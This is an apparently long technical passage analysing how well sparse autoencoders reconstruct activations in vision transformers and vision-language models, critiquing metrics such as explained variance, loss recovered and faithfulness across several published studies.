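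Explained variance is no better at predicting the performance loss. The SAEs at layers 1 and 2 both explain 81.7% of the variance, but the layer-1 SAE adds 1.107 nats and the layer-2 SAE adds 0.130. With a weaker penalty, the layer-1 SAE explains 98.4% of the variance with about 1,480 active features, but still adds 0.062 nats. The layer-5 SAE adds about as much while explaining only 76.8%. The later layers evidently depend on small details of the layer-1 output that contribute little to its variance.

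Within a single layer, though, better reconstruction does reduce the performance loss from splicing in reconstructions. At layer 1, the loss falls from 1.107 nats to 0.835, 0.482 and 0.062 as explained variance rises from 81.7% to 85.1%, 90.7% and 98.4%. Better reconstruction requires many more active features.

The DINO-B losses are easier to interpret than CLIP's because they span a much wider range. DINO has no text encoder, so its classification loss must come from a classifier added to the encoder. The intact model's loss of 1.885 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 15.2% on the correct class. Splicing at layer 1 reduces this probability to about 13.6%, and splicing at layer 8 reduces it to about 13.8%. These are relative reductions of 11% and 9%, although both splices recover around 98% of a 5-nat loss range.

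### Reconstructions that lower the loss

Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions sometimes lowers the loss. In *Prisma*, the TopK SAE on CLIP's CLS token at layer 11 lowers it from 6.7622 to 6.7578, which gives a loss recovered of 102.97%. In DINO-B, the replacement lowers the loss at layers 4 to 7.

The most extreme percentage is 135.77%, for the output of CLIP's layer-11 MLP block. Zeroing this output raises the loss by only about 0.006 nats, so the 35.77 points above 100% amount to about 0.002 nats. A rounding error of 0.0005 nats in one of the losses would shift the percentage by about eight points.

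One explanation is that the SAE removes noise. CLIP learned from a broad collection of web images and captions, so its activations contain information that doesn't help distinguish ImageNet's classes. An SAE trained on ImageNet mostly learns directions along which activations vary across ImageNet images, so its reconstruction may leave out some of the irrelevant information and make classification easier.

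In an earlier example from 2024, an SAE was trained on ImageNet activations of the CLS token at a late layer of CLIP ViT-L. It explained 86% of the variance with an average of 26 active features. Replacing the original activation with the reconstruction lowered CLIP's contrastive loss, computed with captions made from the class names. The improvement appeared within the first 40,000 training tokens. By then the SAE had seen only about 3% of ImageNet's training images and had probably learned mostly broad directions, so the benefit may not require a well-trained set of features.

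A lower loss also doesn't have to mean better classification. Suppose that CLIP's final output has a part at right angles to every class caption, making up a share $\rho$ of its squared length. Removing this part makes the output shorter but doesn't change its dot product with any caption. Every cosine similarity is therefore multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}} .$$

The ranking of the classes and the accuracy stay the same. In the unscaled loss, the correct class's average lead grows by the same factor. Increasing that lead by about 3%, which corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.06$, would account for the drop in loss from 6.7622 to 6.7578. The SAE could therefore produce the whole improvement without correcting any answers if it removed about 6% of the squared length, all of it in directions that no class caption uses.

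This calculation assumes the missing scale factor, so it doesn't carry over directly to DINO-B. But a change in confidence can lower an ordinary cross-entropy loss too. An underconfident classifier's loss falls if all its predictions become more confident, and an overconfident one's falls if they become less confident, even though the top class stays the same.

Random errors alone are unlikely to help by pushing apart classes that CLIP represents too similarly, such as ImageNet's 118 kinds of dog, although this has been proposed as another explanation. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the class scores, so adding zero-mean noise that is unrelated to the correct answer raises the expected loss. Noise could still help indirectly by lengthening the output vector, which shrinks its cosine similarities and makes an overconfident classifier less confident.

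The L1 SAEs on the CLS token show that discarding part of an activation isn't enough to lower the loss. At layer 11, *Prisma* reports a loss recovered of only 84%, equivalent to a loss increase of about 0.023 nats when the reconstruction is spliced in. This SAE explains 65% of the variance, compared with 84% for the TopK SAE that lowers the loss, so it may remove useful information along with the noise. Shrinkage also pulls every reconstruction towards the same decoder bias, which makes different images look more alike. The L1 SAE was probably undertrained, so a better one might still denoise the activations.

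Several measurements could separate these explanations:

- Accuracy on held-out ImageNet images would show whether splicing corrects more answers than it spoils.
- Refitting the scale factor separately for the intact and spliced encoders would remove differences that come only from confidence.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) could supply a reconstruction with the same explained variance. If it lowered the loss equally, the benefit would come from dropping low-variance directions and not from the SAE's features.
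- A test on web images with their original captions would show whether the discarded information was noise or was merely irrelevant to ImageNet. In the second case, splicing should raise the loss there.

### Accuracy and circuit scores

Accuracy would avoid the problem of the loss scale, but many published accuracy figures come from editing features, not from splicing in reconstructions. Joseph and colleagues switch off selected features to reduce CLIP's reliance on misleading cues, such as hair colour when classifying gender in photographs of celebrities. When they switch off random features as a control, accuracy at most layers is the same as for the unedited encoder, at 92.78% overall and 77.78% for the worst group.

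Such exact agreement probably means that the edits kept the reconstruction error, as in the procedure of Stevens and colleagues. If so, these accuracies don't measure reconstruction quality. Discarding the error should change at least a few borderline answers at some layers. The percentages are consistent with 720 test images, 180 in each of four groups, so even one changed answer would move the overall accuracy by 0.14 points.

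*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes the entire encoder using SAE features. It trains TopK SAEs at every layer of three encoders: a ViT-B/16 trained on class labels, CLIP ViT-B/16, and DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers. It keeps only SAEs with an FVU below 0.15, but its formula divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation instead of its variance around the mean. If the mean activation is far from zero, this gives a lower FVU than the usual formula, which makes the threshold easier to meet. Most deeper layers need more active features or a larger dictionary to reach the threshold, although the last two need fewer.

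To explain a prediction, the method selects the features at each layer that have the most influence on it. The selected features and their connections form a circuit. The other features take their median values over the dataset. The score for the circuit $C$, called faithfulness, is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the score of the target class minus the average score over all classes, $G$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is an empty circuit. This has the same form as loss recovered, with a class score in place of the loss and medians in place of zeros.

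| Encoder | Faithfulness, selected features | Faithfulness, random features |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 with class labels | 94.1% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 85.1% | 27.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 27.0% |

These scores summarise circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, on 1,500 ImageNet images. They show that the method finds influential features, but they do not measure how much performance would remain after splicing. The full model $G$ includes the reconstruction errors as additional nodes, so when every node is present the encoder is unchanged, however poor its SAEs are.

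The errors also matter in individual circuits. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* finds that the error appears to contribute significantly to the next layer's features between layers 0 and 1 and between layers 8 and 9. An SAE can therefore meet the 0.15 threshold and still omit something the encoder uses.

The same paper reports that the ViT's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8% after an intervention against misleading cues. For each of seven ImageNet classes, the intervention removes one feature that the encoder had wrongly associated with the class, such as graffiti for freight cars. The drop of 0.1 percentage points shows that the encoder can do without these seven features on most images, but not that the remaining features could replace the activations.

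### Replacing several layers at once

Results for one layer at a time can't be added up to predict the effect of replacing all of them. Consider a 12-layer encoder in which every SAE keeps 85% of the variance it receives. If each SAE discarded an independent 15%, only

$$0.85^{12} \approx 0.14$$

of the original variance would survive. If every SAE discarded the same directions, the first would remove them and the others would have nothing further to lose, so 85% would survive.

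A real encoder fits neither case exactly. Each layer adds new information to the residual stream, some of it computed from the damaged activations. Later SAEs would also receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so their error could grow. But some damage might fade if later layers did not use it. Splicing in SAEs one layer at a time and measuring accuracy after each addition would show which effect dominates.

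Keeping the error terms in the model avoids this accumulation, but the description is then only partly made of interpretable features.

### Comparison with language models

High percentages can be misleading for language models too. In 2024, Gao and colleagues spliced an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. The loss recovered was 98.2%, but the spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with only about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Loss falls slowly as training compute increases, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in compute.

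Delisle and Tan found that replacing Qwen-2.5-7B's activations with reconstructions raises its loss by 0.115 nats per token, from an intact loss of 2.58. This is almost the same as the 0.113-nat increase at DINO-B's layer 1, but the percentages of loss recovered would differ. Qwen's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so a uniform guess would have a loss of about 11.9. If uniform guessing replaces zero ablation as the baseline for both models, the loss recovered is 98.8% for Qwen and 97.7% for DINO-B.

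Even the matching increases in nats don't show equal damage. DINO-B's loss measures one prediction among 1,000 classes per image, whereas Qwen's measures a prediction at every token. Classification can succeed without much of the information in the activations, such as where an object is or how many there are, as long as the class remains clear. Predicting the next token may require many different details because it can depend on grammar, facts or the exact wording of an earlier sentence.

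Errors also reach the output differently in language models and in CLIP. A language model makes a prediction from each position's final activation, so an error at any position can directly affect the loss. CLIP's output comes from the CLS token alone, so errors on patch tokens matter only if later layers carry them to that token. Some of these errors may cancel when attention averages over many patches.

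Researchers could adapt Gao and colleagues' measure to vision by training CLIP models with different amounts of compute and finding the intact model that matches the spliced encoder's accuracy on several tasks. If splicing made a large encoder perform like one trained with a tenth of the compute, the loss would be serious even if the percentage recovered was close to 100%. The tasks should include some that depend on detail, such as counting or locating objects, because ImageNet accuracy alone might not depend on the information that the SAE discards.

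## How well are image tokens reconstructed inside vision-language models?

In LLaVA-MORE, a vision-language model built on Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs reconstruct image tokens less accurately than text tokens, but the comparison is biased in favour of text. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, replacing image tokens with their reconstructions only slightly lowers accuracy on question-answering benchmarks. This may be partly because the model's later layers make little use of image tokens, so reconstruction errors there have little effect.

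A vision-language model is well suited to comparing image and text tokens, because both pass through the same layers and have the same number of dimensions. If we compare CLIP with GPT-2 instead, we can't separate the effect of images from the effects of different architectures and training tasks.

The LLaVA-NeXT results come from *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025). *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) further trained published language-model SAEs for LLaVA-MORE and two other models. *SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on text with SAEs trained on documents that mix text and images. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) added a training penalty that encourages each feature to cover one coherent region of a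 picture.

| Source | Model | Layers | SAE type | Dictionary size | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 7B (Vicuna version) | 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | L1 | 32,768 | 5 |
| Batra and colleagues | LLaVA-MORE | All 32 | TopK | 32,768 | 50 |
| Batra and colleagues | PaliGemma 2 | All 26 | JumpReLU | 16,384 | 50 (target) |
| Lou and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 7B (Mistral version) | 16 | L1 | 65,536 | 193 |
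| Lou and colleagues | Chameleon-7B and Anole-7B | 8 | L1 | 131,072 | 50 |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5, 10, 15, 20 | TopK | 32 times the width | 256 |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5, 10, 15, 20 | TopK with region penalty | 32 times the width | 180 to 215 |

L0 ranges from 5 to 256 across the rows. If each doubling of L0 removed 15% to 20% of the remaining error, as on CLIP's output, going from 5 to 256 would by itself reduce the error by 60% to 70%. Scores from different rows are therefore a poor guide to which model's activations are easier to reconstruct.

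### Error by token type in LLaVA-MORE

Batra and colleagues recorded each model's activations on 50,000 pictures and questions from VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs. They then trained three versions of each SAE with the same settings: one on all tokens, one on image tokens only, and one on text tokens only.

In LLaVA-MORE, the text-only SAEs have the lowest FVU across the layers. Their error quickly falls close to zero, while that of the image-only and full-sequence SAEs falls more slowly and levels off at a higher value. The paper plots these curves only for LLaVA-MORE and gives no table of values. The third model, InternVL3.5-2B, also has SAEs with 50 active features and 32,768 dictionary entries.

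Batra and colleagues don't specify which tokens they scored each version on. Most likely, they scored each SAE on the kind of token it was trained on. They attribute the low text FVU to the similarity between text activations in LLaVA-MORE and those in the original language model, which would explain a low score on text tokens but not on image tokens. A text-only SAE would also be unlikely to have the lowest FVU on full sequences, where nearly all the tokens are image tokens, which it never learned to reconstruct.

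A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) close to zero is surprising even for text, because the training started from the Llama Scope SAEs. Delisle and Tan found that those SAEs leave 32% to 42% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's activations unexplained, excluding start, end and padding tokens. The Llama Scope SAEs use about 30 active features, and raising that number to 50 should reduce the error only moderately.

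One possible explanation is the massive activation at the start of each sequence, which dominates the variance in Llama-3.1-8B. If the start marker counts as text, it makes up a much larger share of the text tokens than of the whole sequence.

Suppose a sequence has 576 image tokens and 30 text tokens, including the start marker. The start marker lies at a distance of 100 from all the other tokens, which have a variance of 1 around a common mean. An SAE reconstructs the start marker perfectly but misses 30% of the variance in both the image tokens and the other text tokens.

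| Tokens scored | Share that are start markers | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1 in 30 | 0.0009 |
| Full sequence | 1 in 606 | 0.017 |
| Image only | None | 0.30 |

In this invented example, the text score is more than 300 times better than the image score, although the SAE reconstructs ordinary tokens of both kinds equally well. A start marker could therefore give text a large advantage, though image tokens can have outliers of their own. Reporting content FVU separately for image and text tokens would show whether the marker caused the gap.

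Text tokens may also be reconstructed better because the text is repetitive. VQAv2 questions are short, and many begin with the same few words. Prompts for vision-language models also tend to surround the question with fixed wording. Activations on such text vary less than those on the web pages and books that language-model SAEs are usually trained on, and an SAE can devote features to the most common phrases. The images in VQAv2 are much more varied.

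### The effect of starting from a language dictionary

Starting from language-model SAEs favored text, because their dictionaries already contained directions for text in nearly the same network. The image-only SAEs had to replace many of those directions. When Batra and colleagues compared the dictionaries before and after training, the text-only versions had changed little at any layer. The image-only and full-sequence versions had changed a lot in the early layers and less in the deeper ones.

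That pattern suggests that image tokens are least like text just after they enter the language model. Rajaram and colleagues found something similar in LLaVA-NeXT, where people who examined individual features judged more of them to have matching image and text meanings in later layers than in earlier ones. A language dictionary should therefore raise the reconstruction error of image tokens most in early layers.

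In PaliGemma 2, three quarters of the features in the text-only SAEs still have a cosine similarity of at least 0.88 with their original directions. Batra and colleagues also trained these SAEs a second time at eight layers, with a different random seed and data order. Matching features in the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93. Batra and colleagues present this as evidence that the dictionary is reproducible, but some of the agreement comes from starting both runs from the same language SAE.

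The starting point matters more because there is little training data. At 30 text tokens per example, 50,000 questions supply 1.5 million text tokens, or about 46 for each entry in the LLaVA-MORE dictionary. A dictionary trained from scratch could hardly learn to reconstruct text from so few tokens, so most of the text-only SAEs' accuracy probably comes from Llama Scope. Even the nearly 29 million image tokens amount to only about 880 per dictionary entry, compared with about 12,200 for Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs.

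Batra and colleagues trained one version from a random start on full sequences, and it had the highest FVU of all. The fair comparison is with the full-sequence version that started from Llama Scope, a language dictionary. Starting from Llama Scope lowered FVU even though about 95% of the tokens were image tokens. This could mean that image and text activations share many directions, or that the random dictionary needed more training.

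Another test supports the second explanation. Batra and colleagues looked for features linked to spatial relations, such as one object being above another. In the randomly initialized SAE, the ten features most strongly associated with these relations were active in every example of the spatial test. Removing them one at a time changed accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points, while removing the features found by adapting the language SAE lowered it by an average of 10.1 points. The randomly initialized SAE had apparently not learned useful features for this task.

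These removal tests subtract one direction from the model's own activations at text positions and leave the rest unchanged. The model never runs on an SAE's output, so the tests don't measure reconstruction.

A fair comparison of token types would train the image-only and text-only SAEs on equal numbers of distinct tokens, starting both from random weights or both from the full-sequence SAE. Without such a test, the LLaVA-MORE curves are good evidence that a language dictionary adapts more easily to text tokens in a vision-language model than to image tokens, but weaker evidence that image tokens are inherently harder to reconstruct.

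### Replacing image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT

Rajaram and colleagues trained their SAEs from scratch on ShareGPT4V, a dataset of 1.2 million captioned images. They used 1.5 billion image and text tokens, shuffled together, or about 46,000 per dictionary entry. These SAEs had much more training data than those for LLaVA-MORE, but they use only five active features per token on average.

An average of five active features per token is very low for an activation with 4,096 dimensions. Language-model SAEs commonly use 20 to 100. The average combines image and text tokens, so one type of token may use considerably more features than the other.

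Rajaram and colleagues spliced SAE reconstructions into the model on held-out examples from ShareGPT4V, replacing the activations of text tokens only, image tokens only, or all tokens. They then calculated the loss recovered relative to zero ablation. They present the scores in a graph and describe them as fairly competitive with those of language-only SAEs.

The model's accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks (MMMU, its harder successor MMMU-Pro, and A-OKVQA) fell slightly when reconstructions replaced the activations at the image tokens. With reconstructions at every token, accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing, and the model no longer gave coherent answers.

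Five features per image token evidently preserve most of what the model needs to answer these questions, possibly because neighbouring image tokens often contain similar information. LLaVA-1.5, an earlier model in the same family, passes 576 image tokens per picture to its language model. *TORINO* (Renzulli, Spadaro and colleagues, 2026) groups image tokens with shared features and passes on one token per group. It reports little loss of performance at moderate levels of reduction. If a model can do without many image tokens, it can probably tolerate errors in individual ones when their neighbours supply the same information.

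### Later layers make little use of image tokens

Another experiment in *Line of Sight* is a reason for caution about the splicing result. Rajaram and colleagues set every image token to zero at a chosen layer and asked the model to describe the picture. This destroyed the model's performance when done in the early layers, but barely affected the coherence of the descriptions when done after layer 12.

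One paper concludes that information about the picture moves from the image tokens to the text tokens in the early and middle layers. Its steering experiments support this. Adding a direction for another object to all the image tokens could make the model describe that object, but doing so in deeper layers had less effect.

The model makes its predictions at text positions, so an error in an image token can affect them only if a later layer's attention copies information from that token to a text position. Once the text tokens contain the image information needed for the prediction, even a very poor reconstruction of the image tokens may do no harm. Three of the five SAEs, at layers 16, 20 and 24, are in the part of the model where zeroing image tokens has little effect.

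The usual splicing measures can't separate a good reconstruction from an unused one. In this invented example, the SAEs at both layers could have the same FVU on image tokens:

| | Layer 8 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact loss | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loss with image tokens spliced | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Loss with image tokens zeroed | 3.00 | 1.05 |
| Splice cost | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Loss recovered | 95% | 80% |

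Replacing image tokens with their SAE reconstructions raises the model's loss by a tenth as much at layer 20, because the model hardly uses those tokens there. Loss recovered makes the layer 20 reconstructions look worse, because zeroing the tokens also raises the loss very little. Neither metric measures how much of the activation the SAE reconstructed.

In the zeroing experiment, GPT-4o-mini rated the descriptions for coherence, and the people who checked its ratings chose the more grammatical of two answers. A fluent description of the wrong object could therefore score well. The results show that the vision-language model can still write after losing its image tokens at layer 12, but it is less clear whether it still describes the picture correctly.

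Measuring benchmark accuracy with the image tokens zeroed at layer 16 would settle this. If the model answered almost as many questions correctly as it does with intact tokens, its good score with reconstructions at that layer would be little evidence that the SAE preserves the image information the model uses. If zeroing caused a large drop and reconstruction didn't, the score would be strong evidence that it does.

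Linear classifiers could test SAE reconstructions in the later layers without relying on how the model uses the tokens. Rajaram and colleagues averaged the image tokens of each picture and trained a linear classifier to identify its ImageNet class. The classifiers performed well throughout the model, so the tokens still contain this information after the model has mostly stopped using it. Running the same classifiers on SAE reconstructions would show how much of the information the SAE preserves.

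The SAE dictionary does contain directions related to these classes. Rajaram and colleagues took the difference between the average activations of two classes and searched for a small set of dictionary entries that could rebuild it. About 20 entries reproduced most of its effect on the model's descriptions. Fewer than 100 closely matched its direction, whereas random vectors needed more.

This search tests the dictionary but not the encoder that selects features in normal use. It optimised the coefficients separately for each class difference and allowed negative ones, which the SAE's encoder cannot produce. It also used at least four times as many features as the SAE activates on an average token. A dictionary can therefore contain the right directions even when the five-feature reconstruction omits some of them.

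The effects of small changes to a picture can also be hard to represent sparsely. When Rajaram and colleagues altered pixels to make the model give a wrong answer, the change in its activations usually involved hundreds of SAE features. The features that changed most had no clear connection to the wrong answer.

### Why replacing every token fails

Rajaram and colleagues attribute the collapse on benchmarks to distribution shift. Their SAEs learned mainly from captions and simple instructions, while the benchmarks use complex multiple-choice questions. Some features needed for such questions may be missing from the dictionary.

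The loss recovered on held-out captions fits this explanation, since the same SAEs performed reasonably well on familiar text. But the two tests differ in difficulty as well as data. In the caption test, the model predicts each token from the correct previous ones. When it writes its own answer, a reconstruction error can cause a wrong word, which then becomes input for later words. Loss recovered also sets a low standard, because it compares the SAE with zeroing the activations.

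The small number of active features could be another cause. Five features may be enough for one of several hundred overlapping image tokens, but a text token often contains details that no other token repeats. Changing "not" or the letter of an answer option can change the correct response. The final text position also directly affects the output, so the model is less able to recover from an error there.

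Massive activations might contribute too. LLaMA2-7B stops working when its massive activations are set to zero, and Vicuna belongs to the same family of models. If the SAE reconstructs the start token poorly, the error could affect every later token. Keeping the original activation at the start token while splicing in reconstructions for all the others would test this.

Two experiments could separate the remaining explanations. Training the same SAEs on multiple-choice questions would test distribution shift. Raising L0 from 5 to 50 without changing the data would test whether the code is too sparse. If both changes improved reconstruction, the current results would understate how well a shared dictionary can reconstruct text.

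### Training on documents with text and images

Lou and colleagues tested the effect of training data more directly by training one set of SAEs on the Pile, a text dataset, and another on Obelics, a collection of web documents with pictures. Each SAE processed about 123 million tokens. The dictionaries had 65,536 or 131,072 entries, but only about 30,000 became active during training.

The multimodal SAEs had 38.3% of the text SAEs' reconstruction loss on vision-language models and 50.6% on language models. It is unclear what these percentages measure, because the paper defines reconstruction loss as squared error but also reports a relative gap of up to 67.28% between the SAE's loss and the original model's. The original activations have a squared error of zero, so a relative gap from them would be undefined. The reported losses are more likely to be the model's prediction loss after its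 activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions.

If so, a gap of 67% is large. A model with an intact loss of 2 nats would have a spliced loss of about 3.3 nats, a far bigger increase than Delisle and Tan found in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The improvement on language models also suggests that pictures aren't the only reason the multimodal SAEs did better. Obelics contains a lot of ordinary web text, while the Pile includes specialised material such as code, so an SAE trained on Obelics may have an advantage when the test text resembles web pages. Training on only the text of Obelics would isolate the contribution of the image tokens.

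The number of active features differs between the models:

| Model | L0, trained on text | L0, trained on text and images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

Lou and colleagues suggest that image tokens account for the extra features in LLaVA-NeXT. They attribute the extreme value for Chameleon to image tokens, which were absent from the text SAE's training data. Both explanations are plausible, but the averages don't separate image tokens from text tokens.

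The multimodal SAEs need far fewer active features in Chameleon and Anole than in LLaVA-NeXT. If image tokens do raise L0 in LLaVA-NeXT, the difference could come from how the models represent images. LLaVA-NeXT receives continuous vectors from CLIP, while Chameleon and Anole convert images into discrete tokens from a fixed list, like words. An SAE could then use individual features for common image tokens, as language SAEs often do for common words. The SAEs also differ in layer and dictionary size, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation.

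The number of active features also varies within a picture. Lou and colleagues ranked image patches by this number and kept only the top quarter. The model still classified close to 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly, much better than with a random quarter. In a photograph of a dog, the patches with the most active features were almost all on the dog. This agrees with the finding that central patches in CLIP have a higher L0. It also suggests that an average over all image tokens understates the number of features on the main subject.

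### High explained variance in Qwen2.5-VL

Liao and colleagues trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using a single dictionary for image and text tokens. The SAEs explain more than 99% of the variance. The researchers report this score alongside an evaluation on 5,000 images and interpret it as a sign that the SAEs reconstruct image patches well.

The score above 0.99 is weaker evidence of accurate reconstruction than it seems. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the corresponding text model, a single direction holds almost all of the variance. If the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL have a similar outlier, an autoencoder could reach that score while failing almost completely to reconstruct the content of the pictures. This possibility needs checking, because the outlier may be much weaker on image tokens.

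The same problem affects the comparison between the two training methods. The standard SAE uses 256 features per token. The penalty for scattered image regions reduces this to 180 to 215, with almost no change in explained variance. The removed features may have been unnecessary, or may have represented details that contribute little to the total variance, which one direction dominates.

Liao and colleagues also report that features have less consistent meanings for images than for text. For features that respond to both, the standard SAE's average monosemanticity score is about 0.50 on images and 0.87 on text. They infer that clear visual concepts are harder for SAEs to learn. But the score measures how similar examples are according to another model, SigLIP2. If SigLIP2's vectors for short pieces of text are more alike than its vectors for parts of pictures, text will score higher even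 when the features are equally clear. The scores also don't measure reconstruction error.

### How many image tokens should a shared dictionary see?

When one SAE learns from image and text tokens together, the number of each kind determines how much influence it has. Let $\pi$ be the proportion of image tokens in the training data, and let $E_{\text{image}}$ and $E_{\text{text}}$ be the average squared errors. The reconstruction part of the training loss is

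$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 = \pi\,E_{\text{image}} + (1-\pi)\,E_{\text{text}}.$$

With 576 image tokens and 30 text tokens per example, $\pi$ is about 0.95. If one feature is active on 1% of image tokens and another on 1% of text tokens, and both reduce the squared error by the same amount when active, the image feature lowers the training loss about 19 times as much. A shared dictionary will therefore tend to include fairly minor image features before it includes useful but rare text features.

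The imbalance grows if image tokens also have longer vectors than text tokens. Rescaling every activation to the same length would remove this effect, but image tokens would still outnumber text tokens.

Image tokens can also be redundant. A photograph with 300 patches of sky supplies ten times as many tokens as a 30-token question, although most of the patches look alike. Training strongly favors distinguishing slightly different shades of sky, because small improvements on such common tokens add up. Token counts therefore exaggerate how much the SAE learns about different objects.

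The dictionaries in Qwen2.5-VL are consistent with this imbalance. In the standard SAEs, Liao and colleagues classify 18% to 27% of interpretable features as specific to images and only 5% to 7% as specific to text. Most of the rest respond to both. However, they identified text features using one-sentence descriptions of pictures, which would rarely activate features for computer code or legal arguments, so the method probably undercounts text features.

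Researchers can reduce the imbalance by sampling equal numbers of image and text tokens. Rajaram and colleagues consider balancing essential but don't state the proportion they used. Their 1.5 billion training tokens average 1,250 for each of the 1.2 million pictures. An equal split would require 625 text tokens per picture, more than most captions contain. They would have to repeat captions or add other text to reach that number, and repeated captions provide less new information than the token count suggests.

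Balancing also makes the SAE's average error weight image and text tokens equally, rather than in the proportions found in the sequences the model actually processes. Separate image and text SAEs avoid the competition for dictionary entries, but they can't show directly whether the two kinds of token share features.

The proportion affects evaluation even after training has finished. Let $V_{\text{image}}$ and $V_{\text{text}}$ be the variances within each kind of token, and let $\mu_{\text{image}}$ and $\mu_{\text{text}}$ be their averages. The variance of the combined data is

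$$V = \pi V_{\text{image}} + (1-\pi)V_{\text{text}} + \pi(1-\pi)\lVert\mu_{\text{image}}-\mu_{\text{text}}\rVert^2.$$

The last term comes from the distance between the two averages. Suppose each kind of token has a variance of 1 and an FVU of 0.20 when measured separately, and the squared distance between the averages is 4. With equal numbers of each kind, the combined variance is 2 and the combined FVU is 0.10. With 95% image tokens, the combined variance is 1.19 and the combined FVU is about 0.17, even though the reconstructions are the same.

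A combined score can also hide a complete failure on text. If the two averages are the same, 95% of tokens are image tokens with an FVU of 0.10, and the other 5% are text tokens with an FVU of 1, the combined FVU is only 0.145. Researchers would then report that the SAE explains more than 85% of the variance, even though on text it does no better than always outputting the average.

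## How well do dictionaries trained on text reconstruct image tokens?

SAEs trained on text reconstruct image tokens poorly in the early layers of a vision-language model. In Gemma 2, the error falls roughly two thirds of the way through the network, to about the same level as for text. In Llama 3.1, it stays high at every layer unless researchers train the adapter between the vision encoder and the language model to reduce this error. These comparisons use raw squared error, so some of the differences may reflect the length of the image tokens' vectors rather than their content.

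### Error from a mismatch

The error of a text-trained SAE on image tokens measures how far those tokens lie from the text activations it learned to reconstruct, not how easy the tokens are to decompose. An image token that is the sum of only three directions would still have an FVU close to 1 if the text dictionary contained none of them.

The error has three parts. Suppose the text SAE uses $k$ features per token. Let $E_{\text{text}}$ be the lowest average squared error on image tokens that any choice of $k$ features from its dictionary could reach, and let $E_{\text{image}}$ be the same quantity for the best possible image dictionary of the same size. Then

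$$E_{\text{SAE}} = E_{\text{image}} + (E_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{image}}) + (E_{\text{SAE}} - E_{\text{text}}).$$

Only the first term depends on how decomposable the image tokens are. The second is the error caused by directions missing from the text dictionary. The third arises when the dictionary has suitable directions but the encoder activates the wrong ones or gives them the wrong strengths.

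A toy case in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows how the third term can arise. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. SAEs fail to reconstruct the missing pair even when trained with the correct feature strengths as labels, while sparse coding, which searches for the best combination separately for each input, succeeds. An SAE's encoder instead uses fixed weights, which probably correct for overlapping directions only in the combinations that occur in training.

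Image tokens may well contain features that also occur in text, but in combinations that text seldom produces. One patch can include a colour, a texture and parts of two objects, which a single word rarely describes together. Running sparse coding on image tokens with a dictionary trained on text would show how much of the reconstruction error comes from the encoder.

Unfamiliar text causes problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), classifiers that used SAE features often did worse than logistic regression on the original activations when the test text differed from the training text, for example in its language. That experiment measured classification accuracy, not reconstruction. Rajaram and colleagues' model collapsed when reconstructions replaced every token, which they attribute to a similar shift, from captions to multiple-choice questions.

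### Image tokens in a frozen Gemma model

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a vision-language model for this test. They connected CLIP ViT-L/14 to the language model Gemma-2-2b-it through a linear adapter and trained only the adapter, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The adapter turns CLIP's 256 patch vectors into image tokens, which enter Gemma directly after the start token.

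Gemma's weights are frozen, so its text activations stay the same and the published Gemma Scope SAEs fit them as well as before. Google trained those SAEs on the base version of Gemma, while the version used here is instruction-tuned, which creates a small mismatch. The text activations used for comparison also come from the instruction-tuned version, so the mismatch affects both the image and text results.

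The resulting model can answer questions about images, but less accurately than LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present in a picture, its accuracy is 72.6%, compared with 69.2% for the original LLaVA-7B and 87% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On GQA, a set of questions about the objects in a scene and their relations, it scores 39.6%, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

At each layer $l$, Venhoff and colleagues calculated the average squared error over the $N$ image tokens $v_{l,i}$, and the average fraction of the dictionary's $M$ features that were active:

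$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert v_{l,i} - \hat{v}_{l,i}\rVert_2^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f(v_{l,i})\rVert_0 .$$

$S_l$ is called sparsity, although a higher value means a denser code. Multiplying it by the dictionary size gives L0. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, an $S_l$ of 0.005 means about 82 active features per token.

The experiment used 5,000 examples from the instruction data. For each one, the researchers also wrote a text-only version that gave the answer as background information and then asked the question. They ran this text through Gemma and scored every token except the start token, whose massive activation could have distorted the baseline.

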